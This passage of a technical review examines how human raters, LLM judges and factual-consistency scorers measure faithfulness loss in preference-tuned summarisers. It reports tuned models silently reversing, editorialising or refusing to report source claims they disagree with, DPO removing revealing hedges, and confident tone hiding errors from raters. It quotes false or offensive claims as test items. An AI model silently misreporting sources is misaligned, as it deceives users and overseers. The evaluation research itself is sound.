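| Softens the threat | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Reverses the threat | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The softened summary scores best because it mentions the visit to the depot, even though the mention is misleading. The reversed summary ties with the one that leaves the threat out. Coverage measures which facts are present and does not penalise false additions, so it needs a faithfulness check as well. RoSE gives every fact the same weight. Weighting the threat more heavily makes its omission count for more but still does not penalise false additions.

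A model can also raise its coverage just by writing more. RoSE's adjusted score multiplies *f* by a penalty when the summary is longer than the reference:

$$e^{(1-L)/\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and a larger α makes the penalty milder. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset so that the adjusted score no longer rose with length. For a summary 1.5 times as long as its reference, the penalty multiplies coverage by 0.78 for news (α = 2) and by 0.37 for dialogue (α = 0.5).

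### Agreement and cost

Readers agree far more about single facts than about quality. Two of the measures below, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They estimate chance agreement differently, so their values are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Study | Agreement between readers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | Stiennon and colleagues | 72% of choices (chance is 50%) | Hourly wage |
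| Rate from 1 to 5 after reading the article | Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | Alpha 0.22 | $1 to $3 for all the summaries of one article |
| Mark kinds of error | Hosking and colleagues | AC1 from 0.64 (factual errors) to 0.94 (refusals) | £0.60 for two outputs |
| Check a list of facts | Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | Alpha 0.76 | $0.15 to $0.55 for each summary |

Someone also has to write each list of facts, which takes two to five minutes. Suppose a developer uses 500 dialogues to compare a summariser before and after tuning, with three people checking each summary. The 3,000 checks would cost $450 to $1,650 at RoSE's rates, before any platform fees, and writing the lists would take 17 to 42 hours. The developer can reuse the lists for every later version. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trains models to write and match the facts.

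A smaller sample saves money but may miss a real difference. Most studies that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues surveyed used 50 to 100 items. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two news summarisers only if they are more than five points apart on ROUGE-1 recall. For a difference of one or two points, the chance is about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. A finding of "no significant tax" from 100 summaries is therefore weak evidence against a small loss.

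ROUGE is much cheaper, and it ranked RoSE's twelve news summarisers in nearly the same order as the fact lists did. The rank correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.79 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but it was only 0.09 for the pairs of systems with the most similar fact scores. The versions of a model before and after light tuning are likely to be such a pair.

### Ratings that barely depend on the source

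Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also tested how much readers use the source. Workers rated summaries of 100 news articles in two ways. In one, they saw only the summary and had to imagine the article. In the other, they read the article and judged how well the summary captured its key points.

The twelve systems' average ratings from the two methods correlated at 0.93. Both sets of ratings also correlated strongly with length, at 0.83 and 0.88. For individual summaries, the correlation between the two methods was lower, at 0.53. For each of four workers examined more closely, the worker's own ratings without the article predicted their ratings with it better than other people's ratings of the same summaries did.

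The ratings were almost unrelated to how many of the listed facts a summary contained. GPT-3 received the highest average rating of four systems whether or not workers saw the article, yet its summaries contained the fewest listed facts. For an article about a football match, workers who saw the article rated GPT-3's summary 4.00 and another system's 3.33, although GPT-3's contained a third of the listed facts and the other system's contained more than three quarters.

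The readers may still have been right that a clear, complete-looking summary is better, and the reference summaries behind the fact lists were poor. They came from the highlights that news sites print beside an article, which often assume that the reader has seen the headline. OpenAI's labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to these highlights. In 20 cases of strong preference that the team examined, 13 of the highlights omitted a key point and 10 added information not in the article. A system can therefore score badly against such a list because it chose better facts.

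Ratings were similar with and without the article, and this result does not depend on the references. It is the more worrying result for measuring harmlessness tuning, because readers who judge mainly by the summary will rate the softened summary of the angry email at least as highly as the accurate one. A developer can test for this by having a few people rate the summaries without the source. If their ratings match those of people who saw it, the ratings are weak evidence about faithfulness.

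### Confident wording hides errors

Tone can mislead readers even when they are looking for errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers who did not see the instruction marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

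| Instruction on tone | Misreports the source: crowd | Misreports the source: researchers | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 outputs for each tone, so each figure is uncertain by about five points. The crowd and the researchers differ by more than that on the neutral and authoritative outputs. The crowd reported about half as many errors with an authoritative tone as with no instruction, while the researchers found no fewer.

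This could make an alignment tax look larger or smaller than it is. If harmlessness tuning makes a summariser hedge, readers may report a loss of faithfulness that has not happened. The crowd found misreported sources in 5.0% of neutral outputs and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers' figure hardly changed. If tuning makes the model sound more certain, readers may miss a real loss. Hosking and colleagues found early signs that training on human preferences has this effect. Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with reinforcement learning on preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers readers rated equally good. The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the reason.

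### LLM judges in place of readers

LLM judges cost less than readers, and developers often test them by measuring how well their scores match human ratings. The result depends heavily on which humans they ask. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, on 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. Averaged over four qualities, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The smallest version of the model, with one sixty-fourth as many parameters, had a correlation of 0.13 with the experts' ratings and also close to zero with the crowdworkers'.

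Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the article, not with the system that had summarised it. The choice of system explained about 27% of the variation in the experts' ratings and 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. Because the crowdworkers could not tell the sixteen systems apart, they would have found no alignment tax however large it was. Agreement between raters is therefore not enough to show that their ratings are useful.

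The experts had an advantage because they saw each other's scores before a second round of rating. Narayanan could not establish why the two groups differed, and tested only one dataset and one family of judges. The judge also fell short of a human expert, since one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two.

Model judges and human readers can agree about which summarisers are better overall. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowdworkers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The same five models, when judging summaries other than their own, did so in 70% to 95%. Both groups rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness. On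 coherence, the crowdworkers rated GPT-5.4 and Claude above the humans, and the model judges also found the models closer to the humans or slightly ahead.

These readers ranked human summaries first, whereas readers in the RoSE study had ranked them last. The human summaries came from different datasets, and the questions readers were asked may also have mattered. Readers in the 2026 study rated separate qualities as well as giving an overall ranking. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first check for particular errors give overall scores that reflect those errors more closely. Asking readers about faithfulness first may therefore make their preferences more informative.

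Some developers now use models both to train a summariser and in place of readers to judge it. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tuned a dialogue summariser partly on scores for coverage, inference, faithfulness and conciseness from a model that had learned from GPT-4. They estimated readers' preferences with a different reward model of 72 billion parameters. The summariser matched strong baselines on ROUGE and did better on automatic measures of faithfulness and preference. Using a different model for evaluation is a sensible precaution, but two learned scorers can share a weakness, such as a bias towards long summaries.

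### When to rely on readers

Readers are needed to check any automatic scorer on the tuned model's own output. OpenAI's larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs of summaries from the SFT model and 62% of pairs from the tuned model. A developer who tested the scorer only before tuning would have missed this drop. Part of it came from harder choices, since labellers also agreed with each other less.

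The people who use the summaries also need to decide which facts matter. A crowdworker with a list can confirm that a threat is missing, but the depot manager can better judge whether it matters more than the order date. Readers' opinions of a summary are not enough to show whether it is useful. OpenAI's first step, in which labellers wrote down what they understood from the summary before they saw the post, comes close to a practical test. Someone who had read only the softened summary would write that the customer plans to visit, and comparing that with the email would reveal the mistake.

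Reader preferences are least reliable when tuning has changed the length or tone of the summaries, or when the faults are visible only in the source. Harmlessness tuning can create all of these conditions, and readers may also find a milder summary more pleasant. Existing preference data give little indication of how often that happens, because OpenAI filtered out the more profane reference summaries and fewer than 1% of the outputs in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment were harmful. For summaries of abusive messages, checking against a list of facts that includes the abuse is safer than asking readers which summary they prefer.

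## Preference-tuned summarisers under factual-consistency scorers

Readers can rate a summary highly without checking it against its source, so tuning on their preferences could make a summariser less faithful without lowering its ratings. Factual-consistency scorers can test for this because they automatically compare each summary with its source. Their scores show a clear loss of faithfulness in some preference-tuned summarisers and almost none in others. Some of the measured loss may not be real, depending on how often the scorers are wrong.

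### How the scorers work

Many scorers use an entailment model, which reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second. In the basic method, which *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) outlines, the first text is the source and the second is the summary. Early versions compared the whole document with the whole summary and often performed poorly, according to Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. Later scorers, such as SummaC and AlignScore, work on smaller pieces. A typical procedure has four steps:

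1. Split the source into sentences or short passages, and the summary into sentences.
2. Estimate how strongly each source passage supports each summary sentence.
3. Keep the highest estimate for each summary sentence.
4. Average these over the summary.

The softened summary of the angry email has three sentences. Suppose the first two, about the missing part and the refund, score 0.97 and 0.95, and the third, which says the customer will come "to speak to Dean", scores 0.20. The average is 0.71. Adding two accurate sentences that each score 0.96 would raise it to 0.81, so a long summary can score well despite a serious mistake.

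Other scorers use question answering. One model takes a phrase from the summary, such as "to speak to Dean", and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "Why will the customer come to the depot?" A second model uses the email to answer the same question. Here its answer is "to break his jaw", and the mismatch reveals the error. This method takes several models and a lot of computing.

A third method splits the output into single claims and checks each one. *HalluScan* (2026) uses an LLM judge for both steps and calculates

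$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{number of claims the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in the output}}$$

An entailment model can check the claims instead. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested this combination on answers with increasing numbers of planted errors, and recommends it as an alternative to a proprietary model. An LLM judge can also grade the whole output at once, which is simpler but may not show which claim failed.

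### Scores before and after preference tuning

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on summaries of Reddit posts. The PPO and DPO versions were trained on OpenAI's human comparisons. Another version had extra SFT on human-written summaries, which makes it a rough neutral control.

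The table gives results for greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. FactCC is an older scorer trained on artificial errors. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Version | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.54 | 53.48 | 26.01 |
| Extra SFT | 82.30 | 57.05 | 26.53 |
| PPO on human preferences | 75.88 | 47.52 | 23.28 |
| DPO on human preferences | 82.55 | 54.09 | 26.28 |

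PPO's alignment tax is 7.66 points on AlignScore and 5.96 on FactCC. DPO lowered AlignScore by 0.99 points and raised FactCC by 0.61. Extra SFT lowered AlignScore by 1.24 points, so DPO reduced it no more than ordinary further training did. Choi and colleagues ran DPO themselves but downloaded a PPO model that others had trained, so these results don't show that PPO is the more harmful algorithm.

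Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models. They used beam search, which tracks several partial summaries and chooses the most probable complete one. The last row for each model shows their own method, which trains the model for consistency.

| Model | Version | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (406 million parameters) | Before | 84.9 | 43.2 | 25.8 |
| | Human preferences | 73.1 | 41.5 | 22.6 |
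| | Consistency | 94.2 | 65.6 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Before | 89.6 | 30.9 | 26.8 |
| | Human preferences | 81.5 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| | Consistency | 93.8 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Before | 91.4 | 73.7 | 15.6 |
| | Human preferences | 90.2 | 64.1 | 18.3 |
| | Consistency | 93.5 | 84.1 | 15.1 |

AlignScore fell in all three models after tuning on human preferences. The small fall for Llama may understate the effect of this tuning, because Meta had already tuned that model on preferences before releasing it.

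The results for GPT-J depend heavily on the scorer. Both papers tested the same downloaded PPO model, and with beam search both found a loss on AlignScore, 6.1 points in the 2024 paper and 8.1 in the 2026 paper. On FactCC, the 2024 paper found a loss of 9.8 points, but the 2026 paper found a gain of 3.2. The SFT version scored 64.2 on FactCC in one paper and 30.9 in the other. This unexplained difference means that FactCC scores from different papers are not comparable.

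These results also conflict with those of OpenAI's labellers, who rated preference-tuned summaries as more accurate than SFT summaries. The studies used different models, so both findings may be correct. Labellers may have missed errors in well-written summaries. The tuned models may also have scored lower because they included more detail, since each extra statement is another chance to make a mistake.

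Preference data can reward false statements. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, applied DPO to seven models with general preference data. An LLM judge then rated their answers to ordinary prompts, without a source document. The share of answers with noticeable factual errors rose in five models and fell in two. For example, it rose from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B and fell from 42.4% to 30.2% in Qwen3-8B.

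The researchers then swapped the labels wherever the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, and gave more weight in training to pairs that differed in accuracy. Error rates fell below those of ordinary DPO in all seven models. The judge that measured these rates had also labelled the training data, which may have inflated the gain. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can reduce the loss of accuracy by correcting the preference pairs.

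### Training for consistency

Ye and colleagues built preference pairs without human labels. The model wrote two similar summaries of each document, and the researchers scored each summary with SummaC and with a measure of how close it was in meaning to the source. They kept only the pairs in which both scores favoured the same summary, roughly two thirds of the total, and trained on them with DPO.

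On Reddit posts, AlignScore rose by 9.3 points for BART and by 2 to 4 points for the larger models. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, it rose by 24.7 points for BART, from 61.9 to 86.6. Training with a single scorer sometimes lowered AlignScore for the newer models. Training and evaluation used different scorers, but SummaC and AlignScore both rely on entailment and may overlook the same errors.

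An LLM judge of overall quality, however, preferred the SFT summaries to those from Ye and colleagues' models in seven of eight comparisons, and the human-preference summaries in all three. When Ye and colleagues asked the judge to explain its choices, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail. Their own models had dropped some details, which lowers the risk of error.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made their preference pairs by planting errors in good summaries. They replaced names and other specific details with false ones, then had a model rewrite some sentences to add invented material. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with DPO and used GPT-4o to judge what share of statements were supported. Light rewriting gave better results than heavy rewriting.

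The share rose from 0.72 to 0.77 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.81 to 0.86 at 1.5 billion, from 0.91 to 0.93 at 3 billion and from 0.95 to 0.96 at 7 billion. SFT on the good summaries alone did just as well in the two largest models. Even the smallest model's gain is uncertain, because its score after DPO had a standard deviation of 0.04.

Lakara and colleagues also tested the judge on summaries that people had already checked. Its scores averaged 0.97 for the 651 summaries without errors and 0.81 for the 185 with errors. A quarter of the faulty summaries scored 0.88 or more, so a high-scoring summary can still contain errors.

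### Summaries that copy or say little

A consistency score does not measure how much of the source the output covers. The table shows the effect for the angry email, with coverage again counted from the list of seven facts.

| Output | Claims supported | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy of the whole email | All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omits the threat | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
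| "A customer has complained about a delivery." | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Softens the threat | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reverses the threat | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Refuses | 0 of 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |

Four of the seven outputs get full marks for consistency, including one that is useless to the depot manager. The refusal has no claims to score. If the scoring code counts it as 1, a model that starts refusing will seem more faithful, and if the code counts it as 0, over-refusal will look like made-up claims. Developers should therefore count refusals separately.

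Lakara and colleagues noticed that very short summaries scored well, so they chose their best models by the average of faithfulness and completeness. Copying needs a different check. When Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-J to prefer its own beam-search summaries, its faithfulness scores rose from round to round, but it also copied more. In one example, the third-round summary nearly matched the post's title. Choi and colleagues warn that a summariser that copies more may also be worse at filtering out offensive language. Harmlessness tuning and training for consistency could therefore work against each other.

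*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) improved factual consistency without more copying from the article. Many XSum reference summaries contain facts that are missing from the article, and a model trained on them learns to invent such facts. Cao and colleagues let BART assign probability to a special "reject" option when a name or number in the reference was hard to predict. When the model later wrote summaries, the method penalised wording with a high reject probability.

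At the strongest setting, the share of summaries rated faithful rose from 22.8% to 32.3% on FactCC and from 34.6% to 43.4% on a second scorer, DAE. The share of two-word sequences not found in the article also rose slightly, from 74.5% to 76.9%. One rival method that ignored hard-to-predict words during training raised the DAE result to 41.7%, but its summaries used fewer new words, so some of its gain may have come from copying.

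ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 41.4 as these consistency scores rose, so anyone relying on ROUGE would have recorded an alignment tax of 3.7 points for a model that had become more faithful. At a milder setting, people compared 150 pairs of summaries for faithfulness and preferred the new model's summary in 39% of cases and the original model's in 23%.

Cao and colleagues suggest that ROUGE can reward invented facts when the references also contain them. In their example, an article about a new cancer research centre in Manchester gives no funding figure, but the reference mentions £12.8 million. The original model invents a figure of £3.5 million. The new model writes only that details of the centre "have been revealed", which is true but gives almost no information, so it becomes more consistent by saying less. By a hand count, ROUGE-1 is 0.41 for the summary with the invented figure and 0.48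 for the vague one, so this example does not explain the fall in the average score.

### How accurate current scorers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks scorers by how well they judge whether a document supports a claim. Its test set contains 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a scorer accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

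The best results in November 2026 were about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reached this figure with a system that queries up to three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells the system. Practically the same average was reached by the best single model, a "decision model", which is a recent type that answers closed questions with a probability instead of text.

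Four of the datasets consist of summaries. For these, the table compares GauntletScore with one of the decision models it uses.

| Summaries of | Supported, accepted: single model | Unsupported, caught: single model | Supported, accepted: GauntletScore | Unsupported, caught: GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news articles | 97.4% | 36.8% | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| BBC news articles (XSum) | 76.5% | 75.1% | 64.9% | 85.0% |
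| Broadcast interviews | 97.7% | 47.1% | 91.3% | 58.1% |
| Meetings | 97.3% | 64.7% | 88.1% | 72.7% |

The single model missed nearly two thirds of the faulty CNN summaries and about half of the faulty interview summaries. Hobbs and Hinson say the CNN summaries are usually mostly right but have one wrong detail, such as two sides swapped. The CNN figures are imprecise because only 57 of those summaries were faulty. The XSum summaries paraphrase heavily, and both systems wrongly rejected many that were accurate.

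Tests on other data also show that accuracy depends on the kind of text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-labelled datasets, including FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models. Huang and Lane measured how well scorers found sentences with errors. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that were wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the scorer flagged. On summaries, AlignScore reached 0.70 and MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims, reached 0.74. Across all tasks, GPT-5-mini, following a written instruction, scored highest, at 0.69.

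Huang and Lane also tested how well a detector trained on one of the datasets, RAGTruth, could mark the exact words that were wrong. Its F1 was 0.84 on summaries from RAGTruth but 0.47 on summaries from all the datasets together. Some of the human labels were unreliable, so even a scorer that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

If people have labelled some outputs, a developer can estimate the scorer's error rates and correct for them. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unfaithful summaries that the scorer flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. If θ is the true share of unfaithful summaries, the scorer will flag a share

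$$p=s\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

$$\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

If a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 17% of summaries as inconsistent before harmlessness tuning and 24% afterwards, the true rates of inconsistency are (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10% before tuning and (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20% afterwards.

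The scorer flags 80% of unfaithful summaries and 10% of faithful ones. Before tuning, 100 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, and the scorer flags 80 of them plus 90 of the 900 faithful ones, or 170 in total. After tuning, 200 are unfaithful, and it flags 160 of them plus 80 of the 800 faithful ones, or 240 in total. The share of unfaithful summaries rises from 10% to 20%, an alignment tax of 10 percentage points, but the share flagged rises by only 7 points.

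If *s* and *c* stay the same, the raw difference is the true difference multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. For the single model on CNN summaries, this factor is 0.368 + 0.974 − 1, or 0.34, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 3.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the factor is small, because dividing by a small number also magnifies random error.

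False alarms also distort single results. A scorer with a specificity of 0.9 would flag 10% of the summaries from a model that never made a mistake. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara, with error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading developers. It is hard to know how many of those errors are real without the scorer's own error rates.

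### When tuning changes the scorer's error rates

The correction still works when the true rate of unfaithful summaries changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it with different true rates in the labelled sample and the test set, and the average error stayed below 0.007. But the correction assumes the scorer is equally accurate on both sets. A developer who measures *s* and *c* before tuning and reuses them afterwards assumes that tuning changed neither.

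There are good reasons to doubt this. Harmlessness tuning might replace obvious errors with subtle ones that the scorer catches less often, such as a softened threat. It might also teach the model to paraphrase insults instead of quoting them, and the XSum results suggest that scorers wrongly reject more summaries when the wording is further from the source.

The table shows three possible outcomes for the summariser whose true rate was 10% before tuning. The last column uses the old values of 0.8 and 0.9.

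| After tuning | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer works as before | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 24% | 20% |
| Errors become harder to detect | 20% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 17% | 10% |
| More false alarms | 10% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 24% | 20% |

If errors become harder to detect, the scorer flags 17% both before and after tuning, and the developer sees no loss of faithfulness even though the errors have doubled. If false alarms increase, the raw results show a loss of 7 points even though faithfulness is unchanged, and the correction increases this apparent loss to 10 points.

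The remedy is to have people label outputs from both versions of the model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also shows how to calculate the uncertainty from estimating *s* and *c* on a limited sample. That uncertainty can be large. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful labelled summaries from each version, and scorer results for 1,000 more, the standard error of the corrected tax in the example is about 5.9 points. If people check 200 random summaries from each version without using the scorer, the standard error is 3.5 points.

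A better way to combine the two is PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers. It starts from the human result and uses the scorer only to adjust it:

$$\theta=\bar{Y}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

*Ȳ* is the share of labelled summaries that people found unfaithful. The scorer flags a share *p*<sub>labelled</sub> of these summaries and a share *p*<sub>test</sub> of a larger, unlabelled set. The weight λ is larger when the scorer's flags match people's labels more closely. Suppose people find 20% of 200 summaries unfaithful, and the scorer flags 22% of those and 24% of another 1,000. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 20% + 0.5 × (24% − 22%), or 21%.

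Doing this separately for each version reduces the standard error of the tax from 3.5 points to about 2.9. In this example, running the scorer on 1,000 extra summaries from each version reduces the error about as much as having people check another 95.

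## Summarising claims the model disagrees with

The consistency scores so far came from Reddit posts and news articles, and few of these conflict with what a model learned in training. A summariser may also have to report a claim that is false, offensive or dangerous, such as a patient's belief that a vaccine has changed her DNA. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tuned models report such claims as written. The models often changed them, and in many cases the summary gave no sign of the change.

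### 940 matched pairs of documents

Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair are identical except for one claim, which appears in three places. The "confirming" document makes a claim that models generally accept, and the "opposing" document makes a conflicting one. For example, one document states that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA, and the other states that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, so that a model has no obvious reason to distrust the source.

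The pairs fall into three groups.

| Group | Pairs | Examples of opposing claims |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 386 | Infants should sleep on their stomachs; Muslims are criminal and dangerous |
| Capability | 248 | The Sun orbits the Earth; the integral of *x*³ is *x*⁴ + *C* |
| Subjective | 306 | Sex education should teach only abstinence; the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis |

The capability claims are false but harmless, so they show how often a model changes a source's claim merely because the claim is false. The subjective claims are a control, because the researchers expected models not to lean strongly for or against them.

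Each model wrote a one-sentence summary of every document, and an LLM judge gave each summary one of eight labels. The examples below are invented summaries of a document in which a study confirms that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs.

| Behaviour | Example | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes |
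| Open disclaimer | The same, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Added correction | "A study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. However, infants should sleep on their backs." | No |
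| Reframing | "This fictional report describes a study of infant sleep." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent reversal | "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs." | No |

FaithGap is the difference between the shares of faithful summaries for the two kinds of document:

$$\text{FaithGap}=F_{\text{confirming}}-F_{\text{opposing}}$$

A gap of zero means the model is equally faithful to claims it accepts and claims it rejects. FaithGap describes a single version of a model, so it is not itself an alignment tax.

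All 22 model versions in the study had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and every gap was statistically significant in a test for paired outcomes. The average gap was 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on capability topics and −0.4 on subjective ones. Larger models usually had larger gaps. For example, Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

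Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models alter a source only when they confidently disagree with it. The subjective group is an imperfect test of that explanation because it includes a claim that current models would probably reject with confidence, that the Armenian genocide is disputed and exaggerated. Yet models reported the claims in this group almost as faithfully as their counterparts.

### How the gap grows during post-training

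Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a version of each model after every stage of post-training. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the FaithGap after each stage.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
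| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and the last stage did little to close it. In the larger Tulu model, the share of faithful summaries fell from 92.9% to 65.5% for opposing documents, an alignment tax of 27.4 points. For confirming documents, it fell from 97.1% to 96.7%, a tax of 0.4 points. A developer who ran a consistency scorer only on uncontroversial articles would therefore have missed almost all of the loss.

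The kind of failure also changed. The next table shows how the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model handled opposing documents, as percentages of its summaries. The last two columns cover summaries the model wrote after reasoning step by step.

| Behaviour | Summary only: SFT | Summary only: DPO | Reasoning first: SFT | Reasoning first: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, including disclaimers | 92.9 | 65.5 | 79.3 | 69.6 |
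| Hedging | 3.5 | 3.6 | 18.5 | 13.0 |
| Editorial label or added correction | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Silent reversal | 2.8 | 23.9 | 1.9 | 11.1 |

Before DPO, about half of the unfaithful summaries were hedged, so a careful reader might have noticed that the model disagreed with the claim. After DPO, a tenth of the unfaithful summaries were hedged and more than two thirds were silent reversals. Silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of all summaries on safety topics.

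Zahraei and colleagues describe this as DPO training away the hedges and disclaimers that would have revealed the change. That fits the results with reasoning, where hedging fell by 5.5 points, but not the direct summaries, where hedging stayed level and the SFT model had added no disclaimers to remove. There, DPO mostly turned faithful summaries into reversed ones.

### Other output formats

The researchers repeated the test with three other tasks: answering a question about the study's conclusion in one sentence, stating whether the document supported the claim, and copying out the main conclusion. The table shows how much the effect of DPO depends on the task.

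| Output | Tulu 8B: SFT | Tulu 8B: DPO | Tulu 70B: SFT | Tulu 70B: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 6.3 | 26.1 | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Reasoning, then summary | 19.1 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Answer to a question | 26.3 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 35.1 |
| Supports or contradicts | 28.2 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| Copied conclusion | 1.2 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The fourfold increase in the smaller model's gap appears in direct summaries but not in answers to questions, where the gap was already 26.3 points before DPO and then shrank slightly. The question-answering instruction told the model to use only the document, so SFT had already produced a model that would contradict its source, at least in some formats. A developer should therefore measure the tax on the kind of output that users will receive.

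The problem appears in every format. Across the 19 open models, the average gap on safety topics was 30.6 points for answers and 33.0 for the supports-or-contradicts task, and it was below one point on subjective topics. Most open models had little room to alter the claim when copying, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points on the copying task, the largest in the study.

### Training without the safety data

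These stages contain much more than harmlessness tuning. Preference data for a general assistant also reward correct, clear and helpful answers, so a rise during DPO does not show that the safety examples caused it. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B, once on all the Tulu 3 data and once without its safety examples.

A language model identified the examples to remove by checking the assistant's replies for refusals, warnings, disclaimers and other safety-motivated behaviour. The researchers then repeated some of the remaining examples so that both versions received the same amount of training. This is close to the neutral control that was missing from the comparison of LLaMA 2 models with and without refusals.

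| Stage | Data | Safety gap | Capability gap | Subjective gap | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT | No safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO | All | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO | No safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

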